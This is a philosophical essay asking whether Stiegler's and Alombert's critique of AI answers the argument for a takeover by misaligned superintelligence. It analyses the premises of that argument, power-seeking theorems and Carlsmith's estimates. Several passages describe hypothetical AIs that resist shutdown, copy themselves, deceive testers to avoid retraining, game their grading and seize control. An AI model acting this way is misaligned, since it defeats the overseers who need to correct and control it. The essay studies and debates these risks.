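# Do French pharmacological critiques of AI answer the argument about misaligned superintelligence?

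## The question and the ideas it depends on

The pharmacological critique of artificial intelligence is a line of French philosophy that judges AI by what it strengthens and what it destroys in human minds and societies. It began with Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), who took its central term, *pharmakon*, from Plato. The Greek word means both remedy and poison, and Stiegler held that every technique is a pharmakon, from the flint tool to the computer. Stiegler and the philosophers who follow him hold that AI is already doing harm, because people hand over remembering, writing and deciding to machines and lose the ability to do these things themselves.

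A different group of writers, most of them English-speaking philosophers and computer scientists, fears misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field that matters for getting things done, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. These writers argue that such a system would probably take control of the future from humanity permanently, an outcome they call takeover. Their argument relies on the claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay in operation and gain resources (instrumental convergence).

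Stiegler's successors think this way of talking is mistaken. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025), the philosopher Anne Alombert calls the idea of a coming superintelligence a mythology. She finds the same mythology in the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and others warned that digital minds might threaten humanity's future. Alombert does not deny that digital technology is dangerous, but she considers the problem "mal posé" (badly posed). She argues that societies face an industrial revolution that automates mental work, so people should be asking what that automation will do to their minds and their common life.

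Both fears could be justified. A society might lose its skills to machines over thirty years and then lose control to one of them. So a reader who accepts Alombert's argument about lost skills has learned nothing yet about loss of control, unless the French analysis also bears on the reasons people give for expecting a takeover.

### From Plato's story to Stiegler

The central term, *pharmakon*, goes back to a story that Socrates tells in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The Egyptian god Theuth has invented numbers, geometry, astronomy, dice and, most important of all, letters. He brings his inventions to King Thamus and urges him to share them with the Egyptians, and Thamus praises or blames each one. Theuth promises that letters will make people wiser and improve their memories, calling them "an elixir of memory and wisdom". Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation uses "elixir" for the Greek word *pharmakon*.

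Plato has the king answer that inventing an art is one ability and judging its usefulness or harm is another. The king says writing will make people forgetful, because they will trust in written marks and stop exercising their own memory. He tells Theuth that writing is an aid to reminding, and that pupils who read widely without a teacher will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. Socrates adds that written words are like painted figures, which look alive but stay silent, because a reader who questions a text gets the same reply every time. The king's worry about memory applies to chatbots much better than Socrates' complaint, which fits them poorly because they do respond to questions.

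The king's speech is not necessarily Plato's verdict against writing. Plato wrote the dialogue down, and Sutherland (2023), in *Plato's Prescription*, argues that he does not forbid writing. On this reading, the *Phaedrus* is a kind of therapy, a written text that starts its reader toward knowledge and points beyond what writing can do.

Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction, made the double meaning of the word central to his essay "Plato's Pharmacy". Stiegler sums up what he took from the essay in *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, a text for the association Ars Industrialis. Plato opposes *anamnesis*, the mind's own living recollection, to *hypomnesis*, its reliance on outside reminders. Derrida replied that the opposition cannot hold, because living memory depends on outside marks from the start. Stiegler illustrates this with another dialogue, the *Meno*, in which an untaught slave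 boy works out a piece of geometry by drawing in the sand. Stiegler argues that without the figure, the boy's attention would slide from one thing to the next and he could never hold the steps together.

Stiegler followed his teacher, Derrida, up to this point but disagreed with him about what to do next. In an interview with Heidenreich and Weber-Stein some months before his death, published as *Bernard Stiegler* (2024), he complained that Derrida had nothing positive to offer about the pharmakon. Stiegler thought the decisive question was how to turn a poison into a remedy.

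Stiegler quit school in 1968, joined the Communist Party and in 1976 opened a jazz bar in Toulouse, where the philosopher Gérard Granel was a regular, according to an obituary in The Philosophical Salon. When the bar ran short of money, Stiegler robbed banks. The fourth robbery ended in his arrest, and he was in prison from 1978 to 1983. There he studied philosophy by correspondence and wrote to Derrida, who answered and later supervised his doctorate. The thesis became the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994). In it, Stiegler claimed that humans and their tools make each other, a departure from French philosophy's preoccupation with language at the time. According to Radical Philosophy's *Bernard Stiegler, 1952-2020*, Derrida was not persuaded that a driver "reads" and "writes" a car as an author does a book. Stiegler later directed IRCAM, the institute for musical research at the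 Centre Pompidou in Paris, and in 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis to campaign for technologies that would give people skills back.

### Stiegler's terms, with writing as the example

Stiegler wrote in a dense vocabulary of his own, but the example of writing is enough to explain the terms that matter for AI. *Exosomatization* is the production of organs outside the body. *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society* credits the biologist Alfred Lotka and the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen with showing that human evolution proceeds in this way. Humans have spent two or three million years making tools that do what claws do for other animals. A clay tablet with writing on it is an organ of memory in the same sense, and it outlasts the person who wrote on it.

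*Organology* is the study of how such organs develop together with bodies and institutions. Stiegler started with instruments and scores at IRCAM, then widened the idea to every human activity. Stiegler (2020) argues in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* that an analyst has to look at bodily organs, technical organs and social organisations together, because none of them develops alone. For writing, these are the trained eye and hand, the alphabet, and the schools, courts and assemblies that decide who reads what. Institutions matter a good deal in his account of Greece, where once citizens could read the laws they could also criticise them, and the city became conscious of its own rules. The sophists, who were paid teachers of rhetoric, used the same alphabet, and Plato accused them of using it in bad faith.

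This is why Stiegler could tell Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that no *pharmakon* is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb, because its effect depends on the situation and the dose. He distinguishes *adoption*, the practised use of a thing by someone who knows it, from *adaptation*, in which the user gives way to it. An experienced person can take morphine briefly for pain, while an inexperienced one may become addicted. The pharmacological critique is therefore a way of finding out who uses a technology, with what knowledge and under whose rules, and not a call to give up AI. But it assumes that somebody can still change the dose. Stiegler knew that addicts often cannot do this themselves. A doctor can do it for them, but after an AI takeover nobody would be able to intervene in that way.

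Stiegler calls the poisonous effect of technology *proletarianization*, the loss of knowledge and skill that occurs when people transfer them to machines. He takes the word from Marx but applies it well beyond wage labour. In the *Nanjing Lectures*, he argues that workers lost their know-how to machinery in the nineteenth century, that consumers lost the knowledge of how to live to mass media and marketing in the twentieth, and that automated calculation has begun to displace theoretical knowledge in the twenty-first. He reads the *Phaedrus* as the first account of this process, more than two thousand years before Marx.

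Stiegler insists that knowledge can form only by being put outside the head, and that the loss he calls proletarianization begins only when nobody has to internalize that knowledge again. When a student copies out a proof, writing is a remedy if she works at the proof until she can do it unaided, and a poison if she can only recite it.

Stiegler's everyday examples are weaker than his definition. In one, a person loses her mobile phone and finds that she no longer knows her friends' numbers. The Philosophical Salon asks by what standard this counts as a loss, if humans and their tools have always made each other. Stiegler's best answer, in the interview with Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, is that knowledge builds up complexity and toxicity wears it down, as heroin does when the brain stops producing its own substances. This is plausible for heroin, but it is unclear for phone numbers, because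 people may use the freed memory for something better or for nothing much. Only evidence about what they do with it could settle the question.

Stiegler fears most for *noesis*, thought in a strong sense, which interprets, judges goals and breaks with habit. He takes the word from Aristotle, who distinguished the understanding soul from the perceiving soul that all animals have. Heaney (2020) points out in *Rhythmic Nootechnics* that noesis, for Stiegler, always depends on some technique, such as trained speech or a shelf of books, and that people manage it only intermittently. Stiegler contrasts it with calculation. A clerk or a program can find every statute that mentions carriages, but someone must still decide whether a law about carriages covers a car. Stiegler argues in *For a Neganthropology* that nobody can delegate such a decision to an automatic system, because to choose between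 readings is to "disautomatize", or step out of the routine. This is a strong claim, and its importance depends largely on whether it concerns what a system can do or only what deserves to be called thought.

### Four ways to criticise a forecast

Suppose an engineer predicts that a town's bridge will collapse within ten years. She gives three reasons: a scan found cracks in the main girders, cracks of that length grow whenever a lorry crosses, and lorries will keep crossing.

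One critic cuts a sample from a girder and finds sound steel. He has *rebutted* the forecast by showing that one of its premises is false. Another critic discovers that the scanner reports cracks in any girder with fresh paint on it. She has *undercut* the forecast by removing the reason to believe in the cracks. The cracks may still be there, so the town cannot conclude that the bridge is safe and needs a better scan. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction for inferences in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts. His rebutting reasons count against a conclusion, but the distinction also applies to the premises of a long argument, because most of them are conclusions of shorter arguments.

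A third resident points out that the river is washing out the piers. This *supplements* the forecast, because it adds a further danger and leaves the engineer's premises intact. Some supplements also make the original danger worse. If the council has dismissed the only inspectors who knew how to monitor a crack, for example, the collapse becomes more likely.

Then a shopkeeper says that the trouble with the bridge is that the high street emptied once everybody could drive to the city. She may be right, and her point may matter more to most people's lives than anything about steel. But she has changed the subject, because she hasn't disputed any of the premises about the girders.

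"You have changed the subject" is usually a reproach, and sometimes an unfair one, because it is sensible to change a question that was badly posed. But anyone can call an unwelcome question badly posed, so that claim needs to be tested.

Engineers call the growth of cracks under repeated loads "metal fatigue", but they can forecast that a girder will break without using the metaphor. Suppose a critic objects that steel does not get tired, that the word treats a girder as a living body, and that the town should stop frightening itself about its bridges. He would be right about the word, but the engineer could drop it and say only that each crossing lengthens the cracks until the girder breaks. Her forecast would be just as alarming. She would have to give up a prediction along with the metaphor only if she had reasoned from tiredness itself, for example by promising that the bridge would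 recover if lorries stayed away on Sundays.

We can test whether the question was posed well enough by restating the forecast in words that the critic accepts. If the same harm still follows for the same reasons, it was, and the critic should answer it. If the reasons no longer support the forecast, the critic was right to change the subject and has also weakened the forecast. A critic can also grant that the question is sound but say that another is more urgent. That is a reasonable position, but it compares two dangers and so requires some estimate of both.

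Someone must test Alombert's charge of "mal posé" ("badly posed") in the same way, by removing words like "mind", "intelligence" and "want" from the argument for an AI takeover, one premise at a time, and seeing how much of the argument remains.

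## The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would take control

The argument for an AI takeover starts from the claim that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. Omohundro (2007) gave this claim an early and influential form in *The Basic AI Drives*. In a 2008 conference talk about the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play once someone has turned it off, so if it chooses its actions by their effect on its future chess, it will act to stop people from turning it off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, by which he meant only that a system will have them unless its designers counteract them.

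In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Neither thesis explains why developers would build a system with the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer an explanation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

In its strongest form, the combined argument has six premises:

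1. Unless somebody prevents it, developers will build and deploy AI systems that outperform the best humans at the work that brings power, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. These systems will pursue goals. They will choose actions by predicting the results, and when something blocks one route to a goal they will find another.
3. Skill at reaching goals does not bring good goals with it, because almost any level of that skill can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
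4. With methods like today's, developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend or find out whether they have succeeded, so some of the systems they deploy will have other goals.
5. For most of those other goals, a system does better if it stays in operation, keeps its goal, gains resources and stops people from interfering (instrumental convergence).
6. Such systems would overcome human efforts to stop them, and people would never regain control.

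If all six are true, humanity will probably lose control of its future. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their book's title, predicting that everyone will die. That prediction needs an extra claim, that systems in control would use up or spoil what people live on, such as air, water and sunlight. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, criticizes the book for claiming more than it proves. But a critic who rejects the prediction of extinction still has to answer the argument that AI would take control.

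### What each premise assumes

The argument in MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* requires only a system that is competent at pursuing some goal other than its developers' goal. It does not require machines to be conscious or malicious, or intelligence to be a single scale on which machines surpass us, though critics often suspect that it does. Each premise still assumes something that a critic could dispute.

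The claim about ability (premise 1) does not assume that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and invites readers to replace the word with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He adds that people can still rank things that have many dimensions, as when they prefer a mansion to a shack. His version of the premise requires only that a system beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, even if it is poor at everything else. The argument can therefore start from a system that falls short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

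The argument also doesn't require anyone to settle whether such a system has experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, an online supplement to their book, they guess that a superintelligence would not need consciousness. They compare it to a robot arm, which works differently from a human arm and so doesn't need blood.

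MIRI's *The Problem* defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome, so a system can have a "goal" in the sense of premise 2 without having wishes or desires. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way on the board. It changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it, and it never eases off. MIRI expects more capable systems to behave this way in the wider world, because customers want systems that can finish long projects, and long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. This is a substantial assumption, because it requires a system to keep the same aim across many situations and over a long time. A company might get the same work done with a collection of narrow programs that each plan only a short way ahead.

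The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it does not show that bad goals are likely. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He argues that a system could have a great deal of this skill and aim only at counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He does not have to assume that morality is a matter of taste. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. If the thesis is right, we cannot rely on a clever enough machine to become good by itself.

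Premise 4 gives the reason to expect bad goals. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its measured behaviour is good enough. Engineers don't specify the system's goals directly, so they know what they rewarded but not what the system has come to aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", a phrase quoted in Lawfare's review of the book. MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. Humans came to like sugar because sweetness was once a sign of good food, but that liking stopped serving its original purpose when people invented junk food.

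Tests may not reveal such a gap. If a system with the wrong goal can predict that its developers would retrain it, it has a reason to behave well until they no longer can. During testing, it would look just like a system with the right goal. Researchers have already caught weaker systems deceiving their testers. None of this involves malice, and MIRI compares it to builders destroying the crabgrass on a construction site without having anything against it.

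Premise 4 relies heavily on analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and objects that it offers parables where readers would expect evidence. The comparison with evolution omits the fact that developers can inspect and correct their products, which evolution could not do. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training hard against any visible attempt to gain power would help a great deal.

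According to instrumental convergence (premise 5), a machine can have reasons to preserve itself without having a survival instinct. Bostrom points out that most people file their taxes, but nobody would say they have a "drive" to do it. They do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with most other things they want. Similarly, a system whose goal lies in the future has a reason to be running when the time comes. It also has a reason to protect that goal, because it would stop working toward it if given a new one. Information is useful for most goals too, and *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to the book, describes how a system could seek it out systematically without feeling anything like human curiosity.

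Even a modest goal can produce this behaviour. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so doesn't hinder its goal. But he lists exceptions. A system facing equally strong rivals may lose more by expanding than it gains, and a system that needs partners may change its goals so that those partners can trust it.

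Premise 6 is the boldest claim about the world outside the machine. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Carlsmith is more cautious. He warns that a system better than any single expert is not necessarily better than all the experts together, who would have the best available tools and perhaps trustworthy AI systems of their own. A system that sought control would need computers, money, and either factories or human helpers, and it would have to get them without alarming anyone who could stop it. The assumption that intelligence is a single ladder can return here, if someone reasons that a machine with a lead in many separate skills must win any contest. To avoid this, defenders have to explain how those skills would give the machine control.

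### Why most goals favour staying on

Some critics think people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine machines as human. Turner, Smith and colleagues answered these critics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) with a mathematical version of instrumental convergence.

Suppose an agent has one decision to make. Its operators are about to switch it off. If it lets them, the world ends up in a final state called Off. If it prevents them, it can choose among three other final states, A, B and C. Each state has a reward, a number that measures how well the state serves the agent's goal. The agent picks the state with the highest reward.

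An observer who does not know the agent's goal can represent this ignorance by drawing the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, for example evenly between 0 and 1. Ties then have zero probability, so exactly one state has the highest reward. Nothing distinguishes the four states before the draw, so each has one chance in four of coming out on top. The agent does best to accept being switched off only if the winner is Off. In the other three cases out of four, the best state is A, B or C, and the agent can reach it only by staying on:

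P(staying on is best) = P(max(A, B, C) > Off) = 3/4

With *n* states to choose from instead of three, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 91% for ten states and 99% for a hundred. The calculation doesn't assume any fear of death, and with three states, a quarter of the possible goals favour switching off.

The theorem holds even if rewards are not drawn at random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be distributed among the four states in 24 ways. Off receives the 4 in six of those, so staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards. Whenever a goal makes Off the best state, exchanging the rewards of Off and A produces a goal for which staying on is best, so goals that favour Off can never be in the majority.

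They apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and the ghosts stay the same but the scoring rule changes, the player still does best to avoid an early death under most rules. A dead player is stuck on one final screen, while a living one can still reach thousands of outcomes.

In this work, "power" is defined as how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over a range of possible goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states can expect 2/3. More power in this sense is not always worth pursuing. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which moving to the more powerful position is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

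The theorem covers agents that follow an optimal policy, a rule that always selects the best available action, in a finite world they can observe completely. Trained systems usually see only part of their surroundings and rarely act optimally. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they state that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other decision rules, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. For trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still requires that the system actually optimise the reward used in training. Only evidence about machine learning can show how often this happens.

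"Three cases out of four" is also a count of goals, and developers do not choose goals at random. If they attached a large enough reward to accepting the off switch, Off would always be the best state. So the theorem does not give the probability that a real system would resist its operators, though it does show that resistance would not require a special, human-like motive. It also leaves open whether an agent that gains options does so at anyone's expense, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

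### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each one a probability, assuming the claims before it are true. His six claims do not correspond one-to-one with the six premises above.

| Carlsmith's claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier claims | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
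| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
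| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. The last factor is a judgement about value, so the figure for the takeover itself is 5.4%.

Carlsmith's reasons matter more than his exact probabilities. He left a 20% chance that the claim about incentives was false, because collections of narrow programs might do most of the work people want. He was least sure about the third claim, since he could not tell how hard it would be to build systems that behave acceptably in the situations they actually encounter. He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar failure, and he thought people might well contain even that.

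These figures date from April 2021. Carlsmith called them unstable at the time, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. They illustrate how the argument works, but they are not a current forecast.

To lower Carlsmith's estimate, a critic has to show that at least one of the six factors should be smaller. If someone showed that developers can train power-seeking out of their systems fairly easily, and Carlsmith agreed to cut the third factor from 40% to 20%, the result would also halve, to about 2.6%. If someone showed that chatbots are ruining pupils' ability to write, that may be a serious harm, but the six factors and the 5% would stay the same. (If the loss of skill also made people worse at noticing or containing a dangerous system, the fourth or fifth factor would go up.) Alombert calls superintelligence a mythology, but that doesn't change the estimate either until she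 says which claim is less likely than Carlsmith thought.

Refuting one claim would still leave some risk, because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. For instance, developers might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound. He also warns that splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability. A reader who is certain that developers will be able to build such systems, and will have strong reasons to do so, can set the first two probabilities to 100%. The other four then multiply to about 10%.

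### Who holds the argument

People who accept the argument disagree widely about how likely the outcome is. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 out of concern about the damage AI systems could do (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). MIRI quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, and also as saying that 10% within twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments.

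Some supporters think a takeover could come within a few years. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). The worry, according to the report, is a version of premise 4: training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. Forbes Australia also reported that Hinton said at the event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

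The argument has eminent supporters, so it does not depend on one author or one book. Their support does not make its premises true, though, and Carlsmith admits that the people he discusses these questions with most are his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried.

### Objections from philosophers

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They say that the claim that machines will outwit humanity must refer to general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back and reconsider one's aims, but that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a fixed goal. If the two premises require different senses of the word, the conclusion does not follow from them, just as "she keeps her money in a bank" and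 "banks are muddy" do not show that she keeps her money somewhere muddy.

Defenders can reply by using the instrumental sense of intelligence in both premises. Bostrom defines intelligence this way, and premise 1 requires only skill at research, strategy and similar work. Müller himself, in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), described intelligent behaviour as complex behaviour that is "conducive to reaching goals". Müller and Cannon anticipated this reply, and argue that at least one premise is false if both use the same sense. They accept that a badly designed or badly used instrumental system could do great damage, but they do not think it would do so by becoming superintelligent.

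The disagreement is therefore about whether a system could be good enough at strategy to defeat people and still keep a pointless goal. *Orthogonality thesis*, an article on the forum LessWrong, suggests through a thought experiment that it could. Suppose aliens offer somebody a fortune to produce as many paperclips as possible. She could use all her general intelligence on the task, questioning her methods and assumptions at every step, while finding the goal ridiculous. A system that aimed at paperclips for their own sake could devise a plan at least as good as any she could devise for the money.

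The article also gives a condition under which this would be false. A system might be able to keep such a goal only if it had a defect in its ability to reflect on itself, and the same defect might make it a worse planner. That is possible, but being able to examine a goal is different from being disposed to give it up. Carlsmith mentions a program built to lose at chess, which would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Müller and Cannon's objection works against anyone who switches from one sense of "intelligence" to the other. Anyone who uses only the instrumental sense avoids the objection, but then has to show that instrumental skill would be enough to overcome human opposition.

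Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) attacks premise 5. Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out what it would tend to choose. He finds that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later. But he finds no such bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and he concludes that the biases he did find only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

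This is possible partly because most decisions are less lopsided than the switch-off example, in which the agent has three further options if it stays on and none if it does not. A system that could spend an afternoon acquiring another server would have options left either way. If its goal were chosen at random, the server might be useful, or it might be irrelevant and waste the afternoon.

Defenders can answer that companies train systems to run projects, win customers and write software rather than giving them goals at random, and that money, computing power and uninterrupted operation are useful for such goals. MIRI remarks that what looks like power-seeking in one setting would count as "good hustle" in another. This answer is reasonable, but defenders who rely on it can no longer say that the danger follows from almost any goal, so Gallow has undercut the broad version of premise 5.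 To support a narrower version, they need evidence that the systems companies train acquire goals so open-ended that a takeover would be worthwhile, since a slightly larger budget might be enough for more limited goals.

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a system able to improve itself would also become better at improving itself and would soon far exceed human ability. Thorstad argues that this idea depends on implausible assumptions about growth. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. One slow step, such as manufacturing chips, can hold back a process even when every other step has become very fast. Hardware also runs into physical limits.

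How much this weakens the argument depends on the version. Swoboda and colleagues include rapid self-improvement as one of the five steps in their restatement of the case, and MIRI also expects such a feedback loop. Carlsmith does not treat it as essential, and it is not in any of the six premises. Human researchers could gradually improve AI systems over many years until they surpassed the best humans, and the systems would be just as capable at the end.

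Slower progress would still make a takeover less likely, because people would have time to see smaller failures, recall products and pass laws. In Carlsmith's calculation, that would lower both the chance of a trillion-dollar failure and the chance that such a failure grows into a permanent loss of power. But the extra time would help only if people noticed problems and acted on them. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until it had enough to gain from misbehaving to justify the risk of discovery. He also expects some companies to keep deploying dangerous systems after failures become public, because cautious companies would fall behind.

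## What Stiegler and his successors say about superintelligence

Müller, Gallow and Thorstad have studied the argument for an AI takeover and attack particular premises. Stiegler and his successors started from a theory of tools and respond mainly to the popular picture of superintelligence they found in articles, open letters and books by Silicon Valley futurists.

### Stiegler's Shanghai lecture

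In a lecture in Shanghai on 23 November 2018, Stiegler (2018) began by claiming that all noetic intelligence is artificial, and had been for tens of thousands of years before anybody built a computer. He saw today's AI as a further step in exosomatization, after writing, calculating machines and recorded sound.

He then defined intelligence, in animals as well as people, as "the accomplishment of a goal or an aim", and added that the goal need not be a conscious representation. This is close to the definitions that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares use, so Stiegler did not make the common objection that a system without consciousness cannot be intelligent. But he did not concede that AI systems will pursue goals of their own (premise 2). His definition covers living things and people equipped with tools, and he followed Aristotle in treating intelligence as what animates a body.

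Stiegler described AI as a network of platforms, not as an independent agent. He said this network joined three and a half billion people and managed their behaviour using the traces they left, which he called "digital pheromones". AI's founders, he said, had something different in mind in the 1950s. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had worried in 1948 about a "fascist ant-state", and Stiegler thought people could sink to that level if they gave up their knowledge. He was speaking four years before ChatGPT, when his account fairly described the AI that most people encountered.

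Stiegler took most of what he said about superintelligence from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had called it a myth. He mentioned Bostrom only in connection with Kelly, quoting with approval Kelly's complaint that Bostrom ranks all minds on a single scale. He did not discuss Bostrom's arguments about goals. The strongest form of the takeover argument does not depend on a single scale, so up to this point Stiegler had disputed none of its six premises.

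His corrections of Kelly are more original. Kelly had compared different kinds of cognition, including a squirrel's memory of where it hid several thousand acorns and a calculator's genius at arithmetic. Stiegler replied that Kelly had overlooked exosomatization, the process by which people store what they learn outside their bodies, where later generations can take it up and change it. A calculator performs one function of thought, but a faculty such as judgement is social and needs institutions as well as brains. His example was the library of Trinity College Dublin, whose contents were moving to new media. He thought societies would have to work out again how people can think with a library in that form.

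Kelly had also predicted that engineers would invent ways of thinking unknown in biology, just as they had invented propellers and fixed wings. Stiegler answered that tools have always gone beyond nature in this way. He said that building machines that can beat humans is "the very goal of exosomatization", since nobody would make a bow or a car that was no quicker than a person.

This concedes a lot to people who fear a takeover. Premise 1 requires only that machines beat the best humans at particular kinds of work, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and Stiegler had just explained why people would want to build such machines. To resist the premise, he would have to show that those kinds of work need noesis and that no machine can supply it. He asserted in the lecture that real thinking produces a "bifurcation", a break with the expected course of events, and that a bifurcation exceeds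 all calculation, but he gave no argument for this.

### Artificial stupidity

Stiegler thought the danger of AI was stupidity, which in his sense affects people but not animals. An animal can only fail and eventually die, but the artefacts people think with can also weaken their thinking. He called the result "artificial stupidity". His best example is a program from IRCAM that produced only perfectly correct notes. When it performed the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute*, the music was unbearable.

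The example looks a good deal like misalignment. The program hit every note, as its makers had specified, but missed what anyone wants from an aria. Stiegler drew a different lesson, that a culture needs imperfection and local variety. He explained this through entropy, the physical tendency of order to break down, which he extended to societies. He believed that artificial stupidity speeds up this decline because it destroys knowledge, the only thing that can turn a society onto a better course.

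Lotka anticipated this idea, as Ross (2021) explains in *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis*. Just after the Second World War, Lotka wrote that humans had perfected the organs with which they perceive and act, but that their means of directing those organs to good ends had lagged far behind. He wrote that people had turned from preserving life to destroying it. If this is right, it is dangerous for a society to lose knowledge just as its machines become more powerful.

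Stiegler, too, found the end of humanity plausible. In Shanghai he cited a warning signed by 15,364 scientists and said that the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity dominates the planet, was ending and that humanity might end with it. But the catastrophe he and his circle expected was ecological and social collapse. In his introduction to Stiegler's *The Neganthropocene* (2018), the translator Daniel Ross lists seven great challenges of the age. The list includes AI as a wave of automation that will destroy jobs, but Ross uses the phrase "existential threat" only for the Anthropocene.

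Stiegler's two best-known late books have similar concerns. Stiegler said at Durham University in 2015 that *Automatic Society* describes the decline of wage labour under automation. He argued that the economy could not stay solvent without wages, which had passed the gains from higher productivity on to consumers. According to Bilmes's *Daring to Hope for the Improbable* (2019), *The Age of Disruption* is about why so many young people are losing political hope.

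In *A Stieglerianesque Critique of Transhumanisms*, Adrian Mróz (2019) uses Stiegler's ideas to criticize transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome ageing and death through technology. He objects that transhumanists treat death as a technical defect and life as a process that engineers can measure and repair. But he is criticizing a promise of salvation that people who expect a machine to take over have not made.

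### Alombert on the automation of expression

Anne Alombert argues that the promise and the fear of superintelligence are linked, because both the enthusiasts and the signatories of the March 2023 letter describe programs as if they were minds. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon had already complained in 1958 that people imagine robots as human doubles. Alombert traces the idea of superintelligence to Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google who has written about "spiritual machines" since the 1990s, and to transhumanism, which she considers the main ideology of Silicon Valley.

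She developed her own position in a book, *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity", 2025). She discussed it in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2026) with Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs, and the entrepreneur and essayist Philippe Lemoine. She told them that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She uses "stupidity" to refer to an effect on people, the destruction of some of their mental abilities and a collective loss of meaning.

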